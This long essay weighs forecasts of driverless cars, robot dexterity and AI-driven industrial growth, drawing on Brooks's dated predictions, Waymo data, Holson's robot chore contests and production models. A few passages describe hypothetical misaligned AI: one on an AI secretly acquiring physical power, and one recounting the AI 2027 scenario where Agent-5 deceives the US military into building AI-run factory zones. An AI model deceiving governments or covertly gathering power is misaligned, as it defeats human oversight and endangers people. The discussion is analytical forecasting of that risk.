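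Several companies gave up. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors' Cruise was the first to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, but in 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service and disbanded it in December 2024.

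Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. It stayed small for years and then grew fast. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, a rate that would bring them to a million by early 2026, but Waymo (2026) reported just over 400,000 that February. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gives a later figure of more than 500,000. By September 2026, Waymo was operating in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

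Waymo's growth has slowed in California, its most important state. Hubbard (2026) calculates from regulators' data, in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, that rides there in September 2026 were 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. That is fast for a transport business, but well short of the fivefold annual growth of 2023 to 2025. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles in the state that summer without a passenger.

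### Safety, freeways and remote help

Driverless cars have a good safety record on city streets. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 comparison of crash types, summarises a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, which found that the cars had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles than human drivers would have had. By March 2026 the cars had driven more than 220 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 94 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

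Kusano and several of his co-authors work for Waymo, but insurance claims support their findings. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent lower than for people driving the newest cars. The second comparison matters because new cars have safety features, such as automatic braking, that could otherwise explain much of the difference.

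The crash comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, changed the software and resumed in July. In November 2026, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had banned the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered another closed construction zone, and one had tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways in the rest of the country.

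Dickmanns demonstrated autonomous freeway driving in 1987. Keeping to a lane at speed turned out to be the easy part of the problem, and 39 years later the best driverless cars still mishandle roadworks and encounters with police.

Waymo's cars also depend on people. Remote staff respond to the cars' requests for guidance, and Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 of them on duty for 3,000 vehicles. Gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open, because the car can't close it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that the staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked the streets.

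Brooks wrote in January 2026 that cars were believed to need remote help every few miles. The California data suggest a much lower rate. Hubbard reports 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. The figure may miss help that a car receives without stopping. After questioning seven operators, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" about remote assistance.

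### How Brooks made his forecasts checkable

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published forecasts about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He gave each one a date in one of three forms. "BY" a year means the event will happen by then, "NET" (no earlier than) means it will not happen before then, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050. He has not changed the original wording, and marks each forecast as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic once its date arrives.

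| Forecast | Date | Outcome, and Brooks's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in about 14 cities by September 2026. He has already marked it accurate. |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by 2024. He doesn't count it, because people help the cars. |
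| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models took off in 2023. He counts this as correct. |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | He says he was too optimistic. |

Brooks also says that at the end of 2017 he almost predicted when the price of a bitcoin would fall to $200. It was then about $14,000, which seemed insane to him. He left the forecast out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. The price has since been many times higher.

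SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks most. It had flown 46 times when he wrote his forecasts and 582 times by January 2026. He calculates that the total grew by 38 per cent a year for eight years, which he calls very high for any complex technology. This growth is a useful counterexample to his general view, because rockets are hardware and hard to build.

Brooks's grading can be criticized as lenient, most clearly on his taxi forecast for 2032. He concedes that Waymo's service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he predicted, but he classes it as "hemming and hawing", his category for things that seem to have arrived but aren't what companies had promised. He has a point, since in 2018 "driverless" meant that no human would help. But most passengers would say that they had taken a driverless taxi. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks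 agreed to count taxis with remote helpers towards his 50-city forecast, which he expected to get right anyway, but he has not counted them towards the 2032 forecast, which they would make wrong.

The grade for language models is also generous, because they are a form of deep learning and can hardly count as the next big thing beyond it. Brooks admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be and that he was lucky with the date.

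A bigger weakness is that a "no earlier than" forecast counts as correct however late the event happens. If driverless taxis had never arrived, all of Brooks's forecasts about them would have been right. Only one of his 18 forecasts about cars also has a latest date. He predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now says that forecast is in grave danger. To his credit, he often writes that he was too optimistic even where the forecast was technically right. He had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5 per cent.

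Brooks's forecasts still carried some risk in 2018, because companies were promising driverless cars within two or three years. If the companies had been right, several of his dates would soon have been proved wrong.

### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks explained why he thinks other forecasters go wrong. Technology, in his account, moves on four time scales:

- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration.
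- Hype can go from nothing to everywhere within months.
- Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous use at scale.

Brooks thinks people see improvements arrive every six months after a research breakthrough and assume that factories, customers and whole economies will change at the same speed. Driverless cars fit his account well. Even Waymo's fleet is tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco, let alone the country.

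Software fits Brooks's argument less well. His example is Linux, a free operating system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991 and that, Brooks says, Microsoft adopted only in 2012. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and less than three years later OpenAI said that 800 million people used it every week. This growth shows that software doesn't always take the 20 years Brooks gives it. It doesn't refute what he says about the economy, because using a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a business around one.

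A commenter asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that the commenter wanted to live at a special time. Some people may want that, but their wanting it isn't evidence about the cycles. Like Hanson, Brooks relies on how earlier cases turned out, and the two sides disagree about whether AI belongs with those cases.

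### What a slow rollout shows

The 2007 race showed almost nothing about whether driverless cars were safe enough to sell rides in, which explains much of the gap between the races and the taxis. In Waymo's safety data, human drivers in its cities had 3.9 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 256,000 miles. The cars that finished the race drove about 60 miles each. A car a thousand times as dangerous as a human driver would have covered that distance without an injury crash about four times in five.

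It takes a lot of driving to show that a driverless car is safer than a human driver. If crashes happen at random, once every $m$ miles on average, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-n/m}$. To get this below 5 per cent, $n$ has to be about three times $m$. So a car needs about 770,000 miles without an injury crash before anyone can be confident that it has fewer of them than a human driver. People in those cities have a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 4.5 million miles, so the same test for these crashes takes nearly 14 million miles.

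Waymo's fleet now covers 14 million miles in under four weeks, a distance that would take fifty test cars driving 100 miles a day more than seven years. Evidence accumulates faster as a fleet grows, which is one reason why years of apparent delay can end in a rapid expansion.

People who expect fast AI progress can cite that pattern as strong support. Someone looking at driverless taxis in 2022, after a decade of broken promises and with only a small service in Arizona, might reasonably have expected more of the same. Weekly rides then rose at least 50-fold in about three years. Brooks followed the field more closely than almost anyone, yet the service he expected no earlier than 2032 had, by most people's understanding, arrived by 2024. But the growth is already slowing, and reaching 14 cities after 39 years is a poor model for an explosion in AI capability.

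Driverless cars are also just one product, and their failures kill people. Much of the delay came from a lack of ability, since the cars of 2007 could not have coped with San Francisco, but some came from permits. Waymo had hoped to open in London by September 2026, but Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reports that the company lacked official approval and is not expected to start before 2027. None of this limits how fast an AI system's abilities can grow inside a laboratory. A program that looks for mathematical proofs can fail 99 times in 100 and still be extremely useful, provided a computer checks its answers. An AI company can also use a better model in its own research the same day, without building a fleet or asking a city for permission.

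Driverless cars are more relevant to the claim that such an AI would soon have power over the physical world. An AI acting in secret would have to get through many steps and unfamiliar situations without making a mistake that exposed it. This is more like driving through roadworks than searching for a proof, because it requires reliability in rare cases, which took car makers decades to achieve. But the AI would not have to match a human safety record if it didn't care whom it hurt.

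### Dated forecasts from the other side

Until a forecast's date arrives, a sceptic and an enthusiast can each demand that the other prove their case. Once it has passed, whoever was wrong has to explain why anyone should trust their next forecast. Car executives' forecasts have failed 18 times out of 18, so it is reasonable to ask them to justify any new one rather than just give another date.

Brooks's forecasts would be more informative if he had attached probabilities to them, because readers could then work out a likelihood ratio from his results. Some rationalist forecasters have attached probabilities to theirs. In early 2022 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance, and Paul Christiano 8 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced such results in July 2025. This is weak evidence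 for Yudkowsky's view, with a likelihood ratio of about two to one.

The most detailed forecast from that side is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI progress month by month, from clumsy assistants in 2025 to a program in March 2027 that writes code better than the best humans, and then to superintelligence and robot factories. Unlike most of Brooks's dates, these could prove either too early or too late.

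In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded the part of their scenario that covered 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. One clear miss was their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. They had expected a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best models that summer scored about 75 per cent.

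At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028, a year later than predicted. The scenario would still be far closer to the truth than forecasts of several decades. But 2025 was the easy year to predict, because it mostly continued existing trends. The dispute is over the acceleration that follows once AI does most AI research, which the scenario places in 2027.

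Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented 2027 as a plausible year for a superhuman coder rather than their median estimate, and Kokotajlo's own median when they published was 2028. If 2027 passes without one, they can fairly say that they never called it more likely than not, much as Brooks can say that Waymo isn't really driverless. Both excuses are honest, since the qualifications were there from the start, but they make the forecasts weaker tests than their dates suggest.

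## Robot hands and the sense of touch

A driverless car mainly has to avoid touching things, but a robot that cooks, cleans or assembles machines has to touch them all day. In September 2025 Brooks argued, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that robots can't learn to handle objects from the data their makers are collecting. The essay is the most detailed recent case for the view that ability depends on a body, and it caused an uproar among roboticists. Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher who disagreed with the essay, wrote that at least a dozen people had asked him for his view of it, in a comment quoted by the Deccan Herald.

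### Brooks's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Humanoid robots make economic sense only if they can do what people do with their hands.
2. The companies that build them train them mainly on video of people at work, and sometimes on recordings of people steering robots by remote control.
3. Machines learned speech, images and text from huge amounts of data only because engineers had first shaped the data around human senses.
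4. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and force, so robots can't learn dexterity by the same route.

Brooks has a commercial interest in the answer. His company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will take over most jobs within two years.

The humanoid companies largely accept the first step. The head of Figure, one of these companies, describes a choice between millions of specialised robots and a single general one. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could bring in $30 trillion. But a clumsier machine might still pay for itself. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that a robot working around the clock at a third of human speed would finish an eight-hour shift's work in 24 hours, ignoring charging time. Brooks answered that he expects current methods to fail at teaching robots the tasks at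 any speed.

Robot hands have changed little in Brooks's lifetime. Engineers developed the parallel jaw gripper, two stiff fingers that open and close, in the mid-1960s. It is still the most common robot hand, and one German manufacturer sells more than 1,000 varieties. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

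In the third and most original step of the essay, Brooks argues that people who credit the successes of speech recognition, image recognition and language models to learning from raw data have overlooked a lot of careful engineering. Speech recognition programs usually cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep what a listener needs. Image recognition programs lay the pixels out in a grid and look for the same patterns everywhere in it, an idea that came from studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Language models divide text into about 50,000 common words and word fragments, and GPT-3 first turned each one into a list of 12,288 numbers.

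Later systems weaken that conclusion. In 2020 Facebook researchers trained a speech system, wav2vec 2.0, directly on the sound wave. That year, Google researchers removed most of the built-in structure from an image program and found that, with enough training images, it did as well as older programs. Meta has since built language models that read individual bytes and perform about as well as those with a fixed vocabulary. Shaping the data helps, but with enough data a program can learn much of that structure on its own.

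But all these systems still needed recordings, and this part of Brooks's argument holds up better. People stored text, sound and pictures for other people to use long before anyone trained a program on them. Nobody has a similar archive of touch. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts, and the cameras show where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

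### What fingertips feel

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 pressure sensors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. They come in four types, which differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Biologists have found 15 families of nerve cells involved in touch. One kind of nerve ending picks up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

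Brooks's evidence includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, gives up on a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. The Robot Report, a trade publication, similarly notes that in most simple handling tasks, touch replaces vision once the fingers make contact.

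The videos show how much people rely on touch, but they are weaker evidence that a robot must rely on it too. The woman had spent her life learning to use her hands with feeling in them and then suddenly lost it, whereas a robot that never had touch could learn other methods from the start. Even without feeling in her hands, she succeeded in about 28 seconds.

A reader raised the case of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her movements are very different from other people's and would not be good enough for factory work or nursing. He also gave a better example: reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising several objects there and pulling out the right one. A camera can't replace touch for this task unless it is inside the bag.

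Robots could also gather their own touch data, without anyone recording what human hands feel. Columbia Engineering describes a robot hand that learned to manipulate objects using only touch and the positions of its joints. It practised in simulation, completing about a year of practice in a few hours. This seriously challenges the fourth step. But simulators handle rigid objects much better than wet sponges or crumpled cloth, so the method may not extend to housework.

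Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried a more direct approach, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own and moves both together. The robot hand records what it touches while the person feels some of the force through the joints. Brooks approves of the experiment but thinks it is far from capturing everything a hand senses.

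### Fifteen household chores

Brooks takes his account of current methods from Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with him at Robust.AI. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson explained that the method then working best was learning from demonstration. Someone steers a robot through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds, repeats it hundreds of times, and trains a neural network to imitate the recordings. He listed four usual limits:

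- The person steering gets no sense of the force at the robot's wrists.
- They can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them.
- They can't feel what the robot touches.
- The robot places things to within about 1 to 3 centimetres, a figure he guessed from videos.

Holson thought impressive laundry videos gave a misleading idea of what robots could do, because folding a towel needs none of the missing abilities. He proposed 15 chores that would require new methods, filmed himself doing them, and offered medals. The robot had to work without human control and could take up to ten times as long as he did, a limit Johansson's volunteer would have met easily with her fingers numb. Entrants had to submit a single uncut video at normal speed.

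About three months later, in December 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, which reported success at most of the chores. Two other groups had each completed one.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics, in 18 seconds | Push open a self-closing door: unclaimed | Pull open a self-closing door and go through: Physical Intelligence |
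| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt and fasten a button: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, under easier conditions |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
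| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own fingers: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. That count seems to include peeling an orange, which the company itself did not claim because its robot used a metal tool and the rules forbade tools. The robot also picked the key up from a table, although Holson had asked for someone to drop a keyring into its hand. He still lists a one-handed version of that task as unclaimed. For some chores, the company used arms fixed in place instead of a mobile robot.

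These robots had simple pincer grippers and no force sensors, unlike humanoids with elaborate hands. Holson had expected spreading peanut butter and wiping glass to require force sensing, and handling keys and socks to require many-fingered hands. He had also thought that few builders would let their robots get wet. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

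Cameras near the fingers seem to have made up for much of the missing touch. When the gripper squeezes something, its rubber pads and the object both change shape, and the program can learn from the picture roughly how hard the gripper is squeezing. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread flattening. Force has visible effects in many ordinary tasks, so a robot can often do without measuring it directly.

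This result seriously weakens Brooks's argument. He had cited Holson's list as things any eight-year-old can do and today's humanoids can't, and had written that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough". For at least ten of the chores, visual data alone was enough to succeed some of the time. Holson is also a credible source, since he works with Brooks and had publicly predicted the opposite.

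The result doesn't vindicate the approach Brooks criticised most, though, which is training robots on video of people using their own hands. Figure and Tesla said they would do this. Physical Intelligence's demonstrations came from people steering robots, so its recordings included the exact movements the robot had made. A program trained on video of human hands has to infer how a robot's different hand should move.

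### A success rate of 52 per cent

A single video shows that a robot can do something, but not how often. A robot that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a better than even chance of producing a good video within seven attempts. Physical Intelligence, to its credit, also published averages. Its robots completed the chores on 52 per cent of attempts and, on average, got 72 per cent of the way through them.

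At that rate, a household robot that attempted 20 chores a day would fail at about ten of them. To fail only once a week, it would have to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The company said this was not a focused research project and it had not done everything it could to raise the rate, so 52 per cent is not the limit. But the last failures may be the hardest to eliminate, as they have been for driverless cars.

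Physical Intelligence's most informative result came from comparing a model already trained on many other robot tasks with a standard model that could process images and text but had not been trained on robot tasks. It gave both models the same training on the new chores, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them. The standard model never completed a chore and got only 9 per cent of the way through on average.

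Both sides of the larger dispute can cite this result. As the embodied view predicts, knowledge from the internet did not turn into physical skill, even with several hours of demonstrations. But once a model had general experience of controlling robots, it could learn a new chore in about a working day. That experience also didn't have to come from one body growing up in one place, because programs can pool recordings from many robots.

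A reader of Holson's newsletter objected that a program can fit almost any single task given enough good demonstrations. Holson partly agrees. He told Scientific American that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards working more generally seems to take about ten times as much data. A robot that needs nine hours of data to do a chore in one room would then need 90 hours for somewhat different rooms and 900 for very different ones.

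### Unfamiliar homes and outside tests

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence reported more encouraging results from unfamiliar homes. It had trained an earlier model, π0.5, partly on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. The robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in three homes that had supplied no training data, though they still made mistakes. In the company's tests, a model trained on about 100 homes did nearly as well in a new home as one trained in that home. If that holds for harder chores, coping with a new home may require far less than Holson's tenfold increases.

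Other companies' results are harder to compare. Google DeepMind said in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model learned seven of eight short tasks from at most 100 demonstrations each, with success rates above 70 per cent. The model's successor achieved 96 per cent on Mercedes production lines, but factories keep the parts and lighting the same. Another start-up, Generalist, says in *The Robots Build Now, Too* that its robot copies small Lego structures by sight. Lego requires sub-millimetre precision, at least ten times finer than the 1 to 3 centimetres in Holson's list.

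Figure's claims are the most interesting for Brooks's case because the company added touch sensors within months of his criticising it for relying on video alone. In early 2026 it announced Helix 02, which it said had completed a four-minute household task of 61 actions on its own while walking and using both hands. The robot had cameras in its palms and touch sensors.

All these figures come from the companies, which chose the tasks, ran the trials and decided what to publish. Outside tests have found weaker performance. In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of an earlier Physical Intelligence model in their own laboratory, and on average it completed a little over 40 per cent of each task. They hadn't trained it on those tasks, so the result isn't directly comparable with the company's 72 per cent, but it is closer to what a customer would get from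 a new robot.

More than 2,000 humanoids competed in Beijing in August 2026, and AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reported a new sprint record. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that the robots struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers the practical events the true test. He attributes much of the trouble to small imperfections, such as a cable at the wrong angle or a package that shifted. A robot has to notice that something has gone wrong and decide what to do next, and it doesn't learn this from a demonstration in which the task goes right. The entrants were not necessarily the best robots for such work, but the audience could see their failures as well as their successes.

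Hammering a nail also appears in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, the harder set of 15 challenges that Holson published after the first results. The set also includes catching a thrown egg, separating a yolk with the shell, putting on a duvet cover and sorting a hand of cards. He now describes robots as having the dexterity of a three-year-old with the patience of a computer. He has also dropped his ban on sped-up videos because he could not get robot companies to follow it.

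### How much data robots would need

The main objection to Brooks's essay is that language models became fluent without a body, so perhaps robots could become dexterous from enough video. A reader who raised this objection thought the approach would fail for lack of data, and guessed that Tesla and Figure would need trillions of dollars and 100 years to reach even the level of GPT-3.

Generalist had collected about 270,000 hours of handling data by late 2025, largely by giving people hand-held grippers with cameras and asking them to do chores. That is about as many hours as a 46-year-old has been awake, but it is still small compared with the text used to train a language model. A person reading 15 trillion tokens at an ordinary pace would need about 750 million hours, nearly 3,000 times as long.

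But collecting the data would cost less than the reader supposed. At $20 an hour, 270,000 hours comes to $5.4 million. Even 750 million hours would cost about $15 billion, which is enormous but far less than trillions, and 100,000 people each working 2,000 hours a year could finish them in less than four years. An hour of chores isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, though, and nobody knows how many hours a robot needs.

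Unlike text, robot data also goes out of date when the hardware changes. Fu (2026) observes in a Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, that robot data is expensive and tied to specific hardware and surroundings, and that robots don't yet benefit from scale as language models do. Recordings from a two-fingered gripper may be of limited use to a five-fingered hand with touch sensors. If Brooks is right that robots will eventually need better hands, companies may have to collect much of their data again.

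Two researchers at Physical Intelligence, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that a lack of intelligence, rather than hardware, has held robotics back. Performance on most of the chores supports this, since old-fashioned grippers could do far more than people had got them to do. But their company's two failures at gold-medal tasks had physical causes. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

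### Why falling robots are dangerous

Brooks also argues that walking humanoids are dangerous to people nearby. Today's humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors that quickly move a leg into place when the robot starts to tip. If the robot falls anyway, its stiff metal limbs can be moving fast when they hit someone. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot.

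People who have stood safely beside a small humanoid may underestimate the danger of a large one. If a robot becomes $s$ times larger in every direction, its mass grows by $s^3$. Brooks concludes that its energy grows by $s^3$ too, so doubling the height multiplies the energy by 8. That is right for limbs moving at the same speed, but a taller robot also falls further. The energy of a fall is

$$E = mgh,$$

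where $m$ is mass, $g$ is the strength of gravity and $h$ is the height through which the robot's centre of mass drops. Since $h$ grows with $s$, the energy grows by $s^4$, and doubling the height multiplies it by 16.

A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor releases about 620 joules in a complete fall, roughly as much as a bowling ball dropped from a third-floor window. A half-sized version releases about 39 joules, like the same ball dropped from a table. A falling adult releases as much energy as the larger robot, but people are softer, usually try to avoid hitting anyone, and don't have motors driving their legs as they fall.

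The danger doesn't depend on how well the robot uses its hands, so progress with chores doesn't weaken this argument. But the argument applies only to robots with legs. Holson prefers what he calls centaurs, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base and don't fall over when they lose power. Brooks himself expects that in 15 years most machines sold as humanoids will have wheels, and many will have simple grippers. A wheeled robot would be safer for an elderly person who needs help getting out of bed, as long as there are no stairs.

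Manufacturers could also keep people away from the robots. A commenter from Agility Robotics, which makes a walking robot called Digit, replied to Brooks that factories already accept fenced-off work areas for robots. The commenter gave 24 months as a conservative estimate for a version that could safely leave those areas in an industrial setting. Brooks answered that all timelines are conservative until they aren't, and recalled standing much too close to a Digit when it fell. Scientific American later reported that Agility had spent much of the previous two years getting Digit to work safely in a warehouse.

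### "Not with today's methods" and "not for decades"

Brooks claims in the essay that current training methods won't produce dexterity, and that believing humanoids will match people at manual work "any time within decades is pure fantasy thinking". These claims need different evidence. Even if he is right about current methods, he could be wrong about the timescale, because researchers can add touch sensors, as Figure has, or let robots practise in simulation.

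His evidence for the longer delay is mostly historical. Researchers have been trying to make robots handle objects since about 1960, without producing anything like a human hand. That record is a reason for caution, but it is less informative about methods that are only a few years old. Holson had expected robots to need up to a year and a half to complete all of his first 15 chores, and they completed 12 in about three months. He has since shortened his forecast for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. But like Brooks, he cites how slowly driverless cars went from demonstration to product.

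Brooks's forecasts with specific dates are also more hopeful than his talk of fantasy. In 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available by 2040, adding "I hope!", and he kept that date when he revised his list in mid-2026. In March 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and he repeated this in January 2026. The two forecasts are consistent if robot hands become good enough to sell several years before they come close to human ones. But without definitions of "dexterous" and "pathetic", it will be hard to say whether he was right.

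A robot could be useful long before it met Brooks's standard, which is to do every manual job without anyone changing how the job is done. Employers often make such changes. Brooks describes how shippers adopted soft packages that suction cups can pick up easily, so robots without fingers could handle them. Anyone who wanted AI to act on the physical world, including the AI itself, could similarly adapt a factory or a laboratory to suit robots, though this would be much harder in a stranger's kitchen.

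## How fast robots and factories could multiply

Even factories designed around clumsy robots need a supply of robots, and Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. An AI that was very good at software would need far more machines than that before it had its own industrial power. How soon it could get them depends partly on the arithmetic of production growth and partly on whether machines can take over every job in the supply chain.

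### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, a superintelligent AI called Agent-5 convinces the US military in 2028 that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the US. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. People who have lost their jobs come for the high pay. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, giving detailed instructions for building each factory. Most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

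The scenario models this on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Kokotajlo and his colleagues assume that a million superintelligences could manage such a conversion about five times as fast, which they call a reasonable guess.

In the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière collected, US fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, tank production 4.5-fold and synthetic rubber 4.65-fold. For robots, they suppose that at the end of 2027, when the world might be making 200,000 humanoids a year, the machines become useful enough to create almost unlimited demand. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

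*AI 2027* reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, two years earlier. Even at the rubber industry's pace, going from 200,000 to 12 million would take about 2.7 years. But a three-year build-up at five times the speed takes about seven months, so the factor of five explains most of the gap. Denain and Rivière assume human engineers and managers throughout, so their estimates don't refute the scenario. It is still unknown how much of those three years is delay that better management could remove, and the wartime figures don't show it.

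The kind of robot in the scenario also matters. Manufacturers already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners.

### From directed workers to factories that copy themselves

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and AI-run factories build more robots and factories, whose numbers double about once a year. In the last stage, molecular machines copy themselves in days or weeks, which assumes someone has solved the chemical problems that stopped Drexler's assemblers.

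The order in which AI gains its abilities affects how long the first two stages take. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics expect some bottlenecks to slow AI research and others, such as factory construction and regulation, to slow automation. If both sets hold, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, and uses the proceeds to improve further, over decades. *AI 2027* rejects the first set, so in its scenario superintelligence arrives while factories are still ordinary. The AI that plans the new factories is therefore far more capable than the sceptics envisage.

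### The arithmetic of replication

Suppose a stock of robots and factories takes $c$ years to produce its own value, and a share $d$ of it wears out each year. If it reinvests everything, it grows at the rate

$$g = \frac{1}{c} - d,$$

and doubles in $\ln 2/g$ years. With $d = 0.1$, a stock that reproduces its value in one year doubles in about 0.8 years and grows a thousandfold in about 8. If it needs three years, it doubles in about 3 and takes about 30 to grow a thousandfold. At ten years it never grows, because all its output goes into repairs.

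Reinvestment matters as much as $c$. If the owners reinvest only a share $s$ of output in new machines and repairs, the growth rate becomes $s/c - d$. If they reinvest half, the one-year stock doubles in about 1.7 years and the three-year stock in about 10.

*AI 2027* supports its estimate of a one-year doubling by comparing the weight of a car factory with the weight of the cars it makes in a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year, which weigh some 1.5 million tons in total, while the plant itself probably weighs well under a million tons. But Tesla buys most of the cars' weight as steel, batteries and parts, so a fair comparison must also include the steelworks, mines and power stations.

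Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes that fuller count in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from US government tables that record what about 400 industries buy from one another, and adds the equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. He then replaces the workers with robots and computers and calculates which mix of industries could grow fastest if it reinvested everything. That mix is very different from today's economy. In the detailed version of the calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery rises from 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent.

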